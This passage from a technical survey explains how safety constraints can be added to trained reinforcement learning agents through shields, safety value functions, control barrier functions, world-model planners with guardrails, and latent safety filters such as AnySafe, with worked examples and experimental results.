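where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come, whichever is lower. With disturbances, the second term becomes the best action's value under the worst disturbance. Rewards add up over time, but here a single bad moment decides the value, which is what "never" requires.

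A shield can use V directly. It lets the policy act while V stays well above zero, and switches to the action with the highest V when the policy's next action would bring V close to zero. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues built a framework of this type in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. It can be used with any learning algorithm, given approximate knowledge of the system.

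The difficulty is computing V. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for a robot described by distance and speed, but 10¹² for one with six dimensions. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed learning V with the methods that agents use to learn ordinary values. The recursive equation doesn't suit those methods as it stands, since repeated updates need not converge to a single answer, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains. Their solution was to add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

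V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value. When γ is below 1, the solution can overestimate safety. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 until a collision n steps ahead that no action can prevent, after which the margin stays at −1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this becomes positive at n = 7, so a shield that classifies states by the value's sign would treat the robot as safe even though it will collide. With γ = 0.99, the same error occurs only when the collision is at least 69 steps ahead. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing the value's original meaning to make learning converge, and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

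Learning V also requires training a new component, although the old policy stays fixed. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that estimating V well takes many samples, so guarantees are hard to give when attempts are limited.

Control barrier functions are a related tool. An engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive only in states from which the system can stay safe, and the filter requires after every step that

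h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

for some α between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can then never become negative. With α = 0.2, a robot at h = 1 may lose at most 0.2 in one step, while a robot at h = 0.1 may lose at most 0.02. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, so it slows the robot gradually instead of taking over at the last moment. The engineer still has to find a suitable h. The distance to the wall won't do, because a fast robot may have no action that satisfies the condition. The distance minus the stopping distance works, since full braking keeps it constant.

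### Atari agents that had finished training

The best direct test of a shield on finished policies is *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021). They wrote 43 safety properties for 30 Atari games. Some were general, such as not losing a life, and others were specific, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault or not stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. They took seven sets of agents already trained with five well-known algorithms and ran each from 30 starting positions per game.

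Agents satisfied the property in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property, where satisfying it meant that all 30 runs were safe. All sets of agents broke the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for every set. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but some failures were basic. For example, all the agents let the gun in Assault overheat, which they could always have prevented by not firing.

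Before each move, the shield uses the emulator, the program that runs the game, to simulate the agent's own choices for a fixed number of steps. If they lead to a violation, the shield backs up and searches for safe continuations, then picks the agent's most preferred action that begins one. If it finds none, it lets the original action through. This method doesn't require changing any network or learning a safety value.

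The researchers gave a five-step shield to agents trained with two of the algorithms, DQN and IQN. Without further training, both then satisfied the properties the researchers called shallow, meaning that violations always result from an action within the last ten frames. The shield made no difference for many other properties. DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties with or without it, and IQN had none on 21. When a ball misses every pin in Bowling, for example, the player released it hundreds of frames earlier. Looking that far ahead is impractical because the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 18 possible actions, five steps already allow about 1.9 million sequences.

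A short look-ahead can fail on simple physical problems too. Suppose the robot driving at the wall at 2 metres per second chooses an action every tenth of a second, and its shield looks five steps ahead. The shield lets the robot keep its speed as long as some continuation avoids the wall for the next half second. If the robot drives on for one step and then brakes for four, it covers 84 centimetres, so the shield intervenes only when the wall is nearer than that. By then it is too late, because the robot needs a metre to stop.

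The test also depended on an exact simulator. The emulator is the environment itself, so the shield can save the game, try an action and go back. A robot in a warehouse can't return to an earlier state this way. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned world model, so the shield depends on the quality of the model's predictions.

The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. Giacobbe and his colleagues suggest that ordinary training had not removed the violations because removing them would have earned little extra reward.

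### Where does the model come from?

The main objection to this approach is that every shield depends on somebody supplying a correct model. Könighofer and her co-authors, who have done much to develop shields, state that the guarantees are relative to the model and that a shield cannot prevent dangers the model fails to capture. If the robot's owners don't know that A is slippery, they will compute a shield that leaves A open. Their proof will be valid for their model, but the robot will still have a 52 per cent chance of entering B within seven visits. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods usually assume known dynamics, a requirement seldom met in practice.

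The shield also needs information about the agent's state. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and his colleagues took the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers from the simulator, while the agent's only input was the screen. Giacobbe and his colleagues checked some properties by looking for certain colours in specific places on the screen, and found this kind of labelling the most laborious and error-prone.

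Alshiekh and his co-authors concede that their method's main downside is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, something has to describe that dependence. A retrained policy needs the same information, and gets it from a simulator or from actual violations. A shield's model can also be much simpler than the world. For the tank, it contains the limits on the flow and nothing about energy use. If the engineers are unsure of a limit, they can choose a pessimistic one, which keeps the guarantee but loses some performance.

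Another reply is to estimate the model from data and allow for errors in the estimate. *Robust Shielding* replaces each probability with a range of plausible values and requires the rule to hold, with a chosen probability, for the worst values in the range. The resulting shields guarantee safety with high confidence, and in the paper's experiments they reduced reward less as the number of samples grew. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe region and a separate batch to certify it before the shield uses it.

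Such guarantees require a lot of data when the danger is rare. The owners need 29 visits to A without a slide to rule out a slide rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. An already trained agent passed through A on every run of the short route, so its owners may already have enough visits if they kept the logs.

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, combine a learned model with the exact reasoning of a conventional shield. Their system, SPICE, learns a model that predicts one step ahead. It approximates this model near the current state and proposed action with a linear formula and an error bound. It then works backwards from the safety rule to find the action sequences that satisfy the rule for every error within the bound, and chooses the sequence whose first action is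 closest to the proposed one.

Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1 and a present speed of 0.9. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, with an error of up to 0.01. To keep to the limit for two steps, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1
0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 and the car cannot brake, the shield reduces it to 0.8. If the car could brake, 0.9 would be acceptable, because the car could slow down in the second step.

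On ten simulated control tasks, SPICE had on average 89 per cent fewer violations during training than CPO, and 73 per cent fewer than a similar system that used a neural network to predict long-term danger. Results varied widely between tasks. On the mountain-car task, SPICE had 6 violations and the other two methods had more than 2,300 each. On three tasks it had more violations than the neural predictor, including 1,861 against 1,773 on one obstacle course. Anderson and his co-authors suggest that this is because the linear approximation can be poor and because SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, while the neural predictor estimates danger further into the future.

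These experiments measured safety while a policy was learning from scratch, and SPICE gives no guarantee for its first policy because it has no model at that point. An owner with a trained agent and old logs would be better placed, though the experiments didn't test that case. SPICE also needs the forbidden set to be defined by measured quantities such as position and speed. For robots that work from camera images, other researchers train safety filters in the latent space of a world model.

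## Third view: add the constraint when the agent plans with a learned world model

A shield uses a model of the environment to block actions, but an agent can also use a model to choose them. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, picks the best sequence and takes the first step. People who favour this approach point out that a world model predicts only the effects of actions, so forbidding B doesn't make any of its predictions wrong. What the owners want goes into a separate objective, which the planner uses to compare the predicted futures. A new rule is one more term in that objective, and it applies from the next decision without any training.

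On this view, a planner adapts the whole route to the new rule, as a retrained policy does, but like a shield, it needs no more training.

### LeCun's proposal

The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

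LeCun set out his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's preview of the paper, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module rates how bad each predicted state is. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

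The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. It covers things like damage to the agent and violations of fixed behavioural rules. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward.

LeCun's Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), divides the objective into a task cost and guardrail costs. The task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way, since a robot can drive through B and still reach its goal. LeCun says this scheme is identical to model predictive control, a standard method in engineering. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) adds that the main difference is the learned world model. It also contrasts the design with reinforcement learning.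 In this design the cost function is known, so the agent can calculate the predicted cost of an action without taking it.

LeCun describes such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that large language models rely on fine-tuning. He argues in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that fine-tuning can cover common questions, but there will always be a long tail of prompts it didn't cover. A planner applies its guardrails to whatever situation it is in, even one nobody anticipated.

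His 2024 slides also give a formula for how errors accumulate in a language model's answer. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for e = 0.01 and n = 100. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Errors can also accumulate when a planner chains predictions, although it can observe the world again after each action and restart its predictions from there.

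LeCun calls the guardrails immutable, which fits rules that people know in advance better than rules they add later. His design doesn't exclude later additions, though. Even if training can't alter a cost, engineers may be able to replace it, and the configurator already adjusts costs from task to task. But LeCun's claim is about building safety in from the start, and it is an inference from his architecture that owners could add a prohibition to a finished agent.

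### The planning loop

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner of this kind for simulated robots that work from camera images. The user specifies the goal with a picture of the desired result. The system then does the following:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image as latent states.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random.
3. Run each sequence through the world model one step at a time, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction.
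4. Score each predicted trajectory.
5. Keep the sequences with the best scores and draw a new batch that resembles them. Return to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.
6. Carry out the first action or first few actions of the best plan, take a new image and start again.

A guardrail changes only the fourth step. Let ŝ₁ to ŝ_H be the predicted states over H steps. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

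C_task + λ [C_guard(ŝ₁) + … + C_guard(ŝ_H)]

In the simplest case, C_guard is 1 for a forbidden state and 0 for any other, and λ is the penalty for each visit. DINO-WM has only the first term, the task cost, which is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal image.

On the map, let the task cost be the number of steps to the goal, and let the robot look four steps ahead from S. Only the short route and the long route reach the goal within four steps.

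| Rule about B | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | Short route |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Short route |
| Penalty of 2 | 5 | 4 | Long route |
| B removed from the model | No such route | 4 | Long route |

With B removed from the model, the robot goes to C on its first move, without any retraining. The shielded robot tried A first, but this one doesn't because no plan through A now reaches the goal within four steps. However, removing B makes the model inaccurate, since the robot can still drive there. If someone pushed the robot into B, it would have no predictions to help it get out. The owners can avoid this problem by keeping B in the model and making the planner reject any plan that enters it.

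The robot also has to look far enough ahead. Many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a stored estimate for everything after that. Wang and colleagues describe a system called TD-MPC that works this way, and LeCun's critic can provide the same kind of estimate. But the estimates may have been learned before the rule was added, so they may not reflect it.

Suppose the robot looks one step ahead and then relies on its old values. The trip appears to take 1 + 2 = 3 steps through A and 1 + 3 = 4 through C, so the robot drives to A, has to return to S, and repeats the loop. If it looks two steps ahead, the best plan through A is to go there and back, which makes the whole trip appear to take 2 + 3 = 5 steps. Going through C to D makes it 2 + 2 = 4, so the robot takes the long route. An owner whose planner looks only a short way ahead may therefore have to retrain the critic, even if the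 world model can stay as it is.

### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty keeps the robot out of B only if it is larger than the number of steps the detour adds. On the map the detour adds 1 step, so the penalty must exceed 1, the same threshold that the multiplier had to pass in constrained training. Here the owners can change the penalty and see the effect at the next decision, but the threshold can change too. If roadworks between C and D add two steps to the long route, that route takes 6 steps, while the short route's 3 steps plus a penalty of 2 total only 5. The robot then starts driving through B again, even though the penalty is the same.

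A very large penalty causes a different problem when the planner averages over uncertain outcomes. With a penalty of 10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of entering B adds an expected penalty of 10 to a plan, so the robot would take nine extra steps to avoid that tiny risk.

A hard constraint removes the trade-off because the planner minimises only the task cost and considers only plans in which no predicted state is forbidden. The designers have to decide what the robot should do when no such plan exists or the search fails to find one. Stopping is a natural choice, but a robot driving towards a wall may already be too close to stop.

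It is unclear whether LeCun intends guardrails to be costs or hard constraints. His 2024 slides describe them as costs that the planner minimises together with the task cost, so a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a violation. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes planning as a search "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds like a hard constraint.

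The planner's search method also affects which kind of rule it can use. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how to change its actions to lower the cost. This method, gradient descent, gets no guidance from a rule that a plan simply keeps or breaks. A planner that uses random sampling can still apply such a rule by discarding the plans that break it. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on goal-reaching tasks without guardrails, with the robot carrying out each whole plan without replanning. Sampling succeeded in 80 per cent of maze trials and 86 per cent of block-pushing trials, while gradient descent succeeded in 22 and 28 per cent.

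The owners also have to decide whether the robot should plan for the average outcome or the worst one. LeCun allows for both. Suppose someone opens a bypass from A to the goal that costs 2, but A is slippery and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into B. If a slide's only effect is to add a penalty of 2, the average cost through A is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, so a robot that plans for the average takes the bypass. With the same model and penalty, a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route for 4, because the route through A could cost 5.

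### Goals given only at test time

DINO-WM is good evidence that people can change a planner's goal without retraining. Its encoder is DINOv2, a frozen network already trained to extract features from images. A second network, with about 19 million parameters, was trained to predict how those features change after an action. It learned from recorded movements without rewards or goals, which for the maze were 2,000 runs of random movement.

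Zhou and colleagues then gave the planner goals as images, with 50 pairs of starting points and goals for each of four tasks. The tasks were to steer a ball through a maze, go through a door into another room, move a two-jointed arm into a given pose, and push a T-shaped block into place. For comparison, they trained three other well-known world models on the same recordings, also without rewards, and planned with those. The table shows how often each model reached the goal.

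| World model used for planning | Maze | Door in wall | Arm | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the lack of rewards, which it normally uses to shape its latent states. This qualifies the claim that a world model records only what actions do. Some models learn mainly what matters for their original reward, so they may lack information that a new objective depends on.

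On the door task, DINO-WM succeeded in 74 per cent of trials when it carried out a whole plan without looking again, and in 96 per cent when it replanned after a few actions. The amount of data mattered even more. On the block task, success rose from 8 per cent with 200 recorded runs to 92 per cent with 18,500. Planning took 53 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to run ten rounds of 100 sequences, which is too slow for a robot that has to choose an action every tenth of a second.

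None of these tests included a forbidden state. In principle, an owner could provide a picture of a forbidden situation and penalise predicted states that resemble it. But while a single picture is enough for a goal, a prohibition has to cover every forbidden state. The planner would also have to check the whole trajectory, and in these four tasks the model predicted only every fifth frame, so a robot could enter and leave a small forbidden area between two predictions.

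In the test most similar to closing a route, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on rooms with walls and doors in many positions, then moved the walls and doors to new positions. The planner succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. However, a wall is visible in the camera image, while B looks the same after the owners forbid it.

### Constraints added while a plan is generated

Other researchers have built planners that accept constraints at test time. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser, which adapts a method for generating images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. Diffuser uses this process to produce a complete plan, with a state and an action for each moment, instead of predicting one step after another. It learns from recorded trajectories and then draws plans τ with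 a probability proportional to

p(τ) h(τ)

The first factor is high for physically realistic plans, and the second is high for plans that meet the user's wishes. The second factor can be changed without retraining the diffusion model, so one model can be used for several tasks in the same environment.

Users can control the plan in two ways. They can fix parts of it, such as the first and last states, and let the model fill in the rest, as an image program fills in a missing patch. This enforces the fixed parts exactly, but it only sets where the robot must be at given moments, so it can't express a rule about where the robot must never be. Users can also apply guidance, which shifts the plan towards higher reward at each denoising step, and they can include a prohibition as a penalty in that reward.

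Guidance makes a forbidden plan less likely without excluding it. In Janner and colleagues' formula, h(τ) is the exponential of the total reward. Suppose the short and the long route are equally realistic. Without a penalty, the short route has a probability of

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 73 per cent

With a penalty of 2, the cost of the plan through B rises to 5. A planner that always picks the lowest-cost plan would then avoid B, but one that samples according to the formula would still go through B 27 per cent of the time. The penalty has to be about 5.6 to bring that probability below 1 per cent.

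*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nudge with a hard constraint. The user writes a function b(x) that is negative inside the forbidden set and zero or positive outside it. After each denoising step, the planner solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to that step that makes every state in the plan satisfy a condition. The condition is a control barrier function like those that some shields use, but it applies from one denoising step to the next instead of from one moment to the next in the real world.

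A plan starts as noise, so many of its states may lie inside the forbidden set at first, and the condition moves them out. If it requires each violation to shrink by at least a fifth per step, a state 50 centimetres inside the forbidden area can be at most 40 centimetres inside after the next step. States outside the area must stay outside. This can leave part of the plan stuck against an obstacle, so Xiao and colleagues offer two variants that relax the condition early and enforce it fully by the end.

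They prove that the finished plan satisfies the constraint with probability almost 1. They tested the method on maze paths, a walking robot and a robot arm, and report that it was safer than ordinary diffusion planning. In the maze, they defined the forbidden areas with an ellipse and a similar rounded shape, so the planner needed to know the robot's coordinates. An owner could move those shapes without retraining the diffusion model. A robot with only camera images would need some other way to evaluate b(x).

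The proof covers the states listed in the plan, and Xiao and colleagues leave the movement between those states to a lower-level controller. Shifting a state out of the forbidden area can also produce a path that the robot can't follow. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this second problem in *D-SafeMPC*, where a model predictive controller corrects the trajectory at every denoising step. They tested the method on a robot arm in four simulated settings, three with moving obstacles, and on a physical arm. They report better safety and higher success rates than earlier methods.

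### Agents that use a computer

The same idea could apply to an agent that operates software. Before running a command, the agent would predict what it will change and reject it if the result would break a rule such as "never delete customer records". Because the rule is about results, it can cover commands that nobody thought to forbid.

LeCun argues that agents built on language models cannot predict the effects of the actions they choose, but in his conversation with Manyika he acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to select the best. That selection step could also check each candidate's predicted consequences. The prediction would also need actual control over the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues point to research on computer-using agents as a way to help find where it gains that control, for example through permissions to use tools.

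### Agents that have a world model but don't plan with it

DreamerV3, one of the models compared above, is normally used only to train a policy on trajectories the model generates, which is called training in imagination. The trained agent acts from the policy alone, so deleting B from the model would not keep the robot out of B. The robot's owners would have to retrain the policy in imagination with the new rule, or plan with the model instead.

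Zhou and colleagues did the second when they tested DreamerV3, so the same kind of model can serve both purposes. It planned perfectly on the two navigation tasks but succeeded in only 30 per cent of trials with the block. They had trained it without rewards, so these figures don't show how well a standard Dreamer agent would do if someone switched it to planning.

LeCun's own design can also act without planning. In slides from April 2022, LeCun (2022) proposes "compiling" the planner into a policy by training a network to imitate the planner's best actions. The network can then act alone or give the planner a first guess to improve. If the owners forbid B after this training, the network still outputs the short route. A planner that starts from that route can reject it under the new guardrail, but a network acting alone will follow it into B.

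## Fourth view: train a safety filter inside the world model

Even when an agent acts from its policy alone, its owners can use its world model to train a safety filter. They train the filter on trajectories that the model generates, and leave the policy and the model unchanged. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed this design in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* and called it a latent safety filter.

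The alternatives all require something the owners may not have. To retrain the policy, they need access to its weights, and they risk damaging what it has learned. A conventional shield needs a hand-written model, and planning needs time to search before each action. A latent safety filter works with any policy, even a person with a remote control. It gets its model from recordings and does the slow calculation in advance. At run time it needs only one prediction from the world model and one from a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid the forbidden set.

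The filter also suits rules that are hard to write as a formula. The paper's main example is a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. An engineer would struggle to write equations for a soft bag full of sweets, but people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph. The unsafe set matters here too, because a robot that yanks the closed end of the bag upwards may make a spill inevitable before any sweets fall out.

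### From labelled images to a filter

Nakamura and his co-authors build the filter in four steps:

1. Record the robot's camera images and actions, and train a world model on them. The recordings have to include some failures, because the filter can only protect against outcomes that the model can predict.
2. Label each image as a failure or not. A small network, the failure classifier, learns from these labels to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which should be negative for failures and positive otherwise.
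3. Train the filter in imagination. Each run starts from the latent state of a recorded image, and the world model predicts what follows. Reinforcement learning on these runs produces a safety value V(z), using the discounted recursive equation that shields use, with ℓ(z) as the safety margin. It also produces a fallback policy that chooses the actions with the highest safety value.
4. At run time, let the task policy propose an action and let the world model predict the next latent state z′. Carry out the action if V(z′) > ε, and otherwise use the fallback policy's action.

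In theory ε can be zero, but the team set it to 0.4 in a simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays.

People have to label only the forbidden states, and training finds the rest of the unsafe set. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The team ran the classifier and the safety value on a recording in which the red blocks fell. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected no failure until step 28, when they were down.

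### Tests on a car, blocks and Skittles

The test on a simulated car was the most exact, because the true unsafe set can be computed. The car drives at a constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. The team trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random steering. The filter wrongly judged 0.3 per cent of all states safe and 2.1 per cent unsafe. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where a perfect controller would have avoided it. A filter that received the car's true position and heading succeeded from 246, so working from images made little difference.

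The recordings limited which states the filter classified as safe. When the team trained the world model only on recordings of cars going straight or turning left, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape.

In the block task, the robot's original policy toppled a red block in 18 of 50 runs, even though it had trained with a penalty for doing so. With the latent filter, the robot toppled one in 10 runs and safely lifted the green block in the other 40. Nakamura and his co-authors also tried a filter that estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions above a set limit. With a limit of 0.05, this filter had 11 violations, but the robot completed the task safely only four times. The latent filter's main advantage was therefore that it let the robot complete the task. However, the team trained the failure classifier together with the world model, so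 the task doesn't cleanly test whether a rule can be added later.

The Skittles experiment is closer to that case. The team trained DINO-WM on 1,300 recordings and then trained the classifier separately on hand-labelled images. But 150 of the recordings were deliberate spills, so the team had collected the data with this rule in mind.

The experiments used the same filter with three controllers. The first was a person operating the arm remotely, and the filter stopped a sharp upward pull and slowed side-to-side movements. The second was a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the other about a quarter of the bag. The third was a good policy that spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without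 the filter. These results support the claim that one filter can protect different policies without retraining any of them.

But spills still happened in 4 of 15 runs, when a forbidden state should never be reached, and Nakamura and his co-authors say that their implementation has no formal guarantee. Errors can come from the world model, the classifier or the safety value. The filter also worked for Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The team suspect that the image features carried over to the new bags but the predictions of how the bags move did not.

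### What a second rule requires

Suppose the owners now decide that the robot must not tear the bag either. They can keep the task policy, and they can keep the world model if its recordings show bags tearing. But they need new labels, a new classifier, and a new safety value and fallback policy trained in imagination. Nakamura and his co-authors list this recomputation as a limitation of their method.

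Running the old and new filters side by side isn't always enough. On the map, a robot at A can go on to B or back to S. A filter that forbids only B considers A safe, because the robot can go back. A filter that forbids only S also considers A safe, because the robot can go on. If both places are forbidden, the robot at A has nowhere left to go. In general,

V_both(s) ≤ min{ V₁(s), V₂(s) }

because the robot may be able to avoid either danger but not both. To find the true unsafe set, the owners have to combine the two margins first, by taking the lower one in each state, and then train a safety value on the result.

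### AnySafe: a picture as the rule

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid retraining by making the rule an input to the filter. The user provides an image of a situation the robot must avoid. The world model encodes the image as a latent state c, and the filter uses a safety value V(z; c) that depends on the present state z and on c. To forbid something else, the user provides a different image.

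The filter needs a measure of how close the robot is to the situation in the image. The team used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It worked badly when applied directly to the latent states, because it didn't match what people would consider close to failure. So the team trained a projector, a small network that converts latent states into a form in which similarity reflects the relevant feature.

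For a simulated car, that feature was its position. The projector learned from pairs of images whose target similarity was

max{ 1 − d²/√2, −1 }

where d is the distance in metres between the two positions. Images taken half a metre apart should therefore have a similarity of 0.82, and images taken 1 metre apart a similarity of 0.29.

The safety margin is the negative of the similarity:

ℓ(z; c) = −sim(P(z), P(c))

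P is the projector. A state is forbidden when ℓ(z; c) ≤ δ. For example, with δ = −0.8, the forbidden set contains every state whose similarity to the image is at least 0.8.

The filter again trains in imagination, but with a randomly chosen recorded image as the forbidden situation. It therefore learns to avoid many situations, and the team expect it to handle others that lie between them. The task policy and the world model stay fixed.

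### Choosing the threshold by conformal calibration

The threshold δ determines how large the forbidden set is. Agrawal and his co-authors choose it by conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. Someone first collects pairs of images that should count as the same forbidden situation, such as two images of the car less than half a metre apart. The method then sorts the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the pair at position

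k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where N is the number of pairs, α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pairs and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th pair has a similarity of 0.7, every state with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the user's image counts as forbidden.

If a new matching pair is exchangeable with the held-out pairs, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In at least 90 of those places, its similarity is high enough for the filter to recognise it, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 per cent. Exchangeability holds, for instance, if all the pairs are drawn independently from the same source and the network was fixed beforehand.

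The argument doesn't depend on the classifier being accurate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a poor classifier gets the same bound but typically rejects more safe actions. Even a good classifier can't reach a miss rate of zero this way, because the method needs at least 1/α − 1 examples for a miss rate of α. That is 199 examples for a miss rate of 0.5 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million.

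The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. If one kind of forbidden situation makes up 5 per cent of the matching pairs, a filter could miss it every time and still satisfy a limit of 10 per cent. The guarantee may not hold if the robot encounters situations unlike those in the recordings. *Measuring the Conservatism* calibrates its filters on random actions and leaves extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

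The guarantee in AnySafe covers only the similarity measure, so it limits how often the filter fails to recognise a forbidden state. It doesn't limit how often the filter fails to detect that a forbidden state has become unavoidable, because that prediction comes from the learned safety value.

The team nevertheless apply the same threshold to the safety value, so the robot may carry out an action if V(z′; c) > δ. They prove that this would be correct if the safety value were exact. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers the worst future margin by δ too, so

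V_δ = V − δ

where V_δ is the value that a filter trained with the threshold built in would have learned. For example, suppose the best available actions still bring the robot to a similarity of 0.3 with the forbidden image. The safety value is then −0.3. The state is safe if the threshold is −0.5 and unsafe if it is −0.2, and nobody has to retrain the filter to change from one to the other.

However, reinforcement learning only approximates the safety value, and Agrawal and his co-authors assume that the errors are small. To calibrate the safety value itself, they would need examples of states from which failure is inevitable. These are harder to label than failures, because a photograph can show a spill but often can't show that one has become unavoidable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead makes the filter more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been wrong.

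### How AnySafe performed

For the simulated car, Agrawal and his co-authors trained the world model on 4,000 recordings without failure labels. They calibrated the threshold at α = 0.005 on 3,000 held-out images labelled with the car's position. They measured the safety value's accuracy on 50 constraint images, and tested the fallback policy from 250 starts where avoiding the forbidden area was possible. The fixed filters in the table were built for one area in the middle of the map and tested only there.

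| Filter | Input | Unsafe states judged safe | Starts from which the car stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | True position and heading | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Adjustable rule | True position and heading | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Fixed rule | Camera images | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | Camera images | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without projector | Camera images | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe kept the car safe from 231 starts, compared with 227 for the fixed filter that used images. A difference of four starts on different tests doesn't show that AnySafe is better, but it does support the claim that making the filter adjustable weakened the fallback policy only slightly. The safety value worsened more, since it labelled twice as many unsafe states safe. The table also shows that the calibration guarantee is a poor guide to the safety of the whole system. The similarity measure should miss at most 0.5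 per cent of matching pairs, yet the car entered the forbidden area from 7.6 per cent of starts.

Without the projector, the safety value was wrong for almost half the unsafe states, but the fallback policy still kept the car safe for 83.6 per cent of starting states. Many of the starting states were probably easy, so the last column is a lenient measure.

The team also recalibrated the filter, without retraining it, for forbidden areas with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, and the car stayed safe from 90.8, 88.0 and 92.4 per cent of starts.

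They then tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. They trained the world model, again DINO-WM, on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements. They trained the projector on 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the objects in the image, and calibrated the threshold on 4,000 labelled images with α = 0.1.

For the main test, a person recorded 30 sequences that swept the chocolates close to various forbidden areas. The robot replayed them with the filter switched on, and the chocolates came closer than allowed less than 2 per cent of the time. Three fixed latent filters, each trained for one area, did worse. The comparison favoured AnySafe because many test images matched none of those three areas. When an image did match, AnySafe's safety values resembled those of the fixed filter for that area. When the team chose an area between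 two of the three, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

### How much "any" covers

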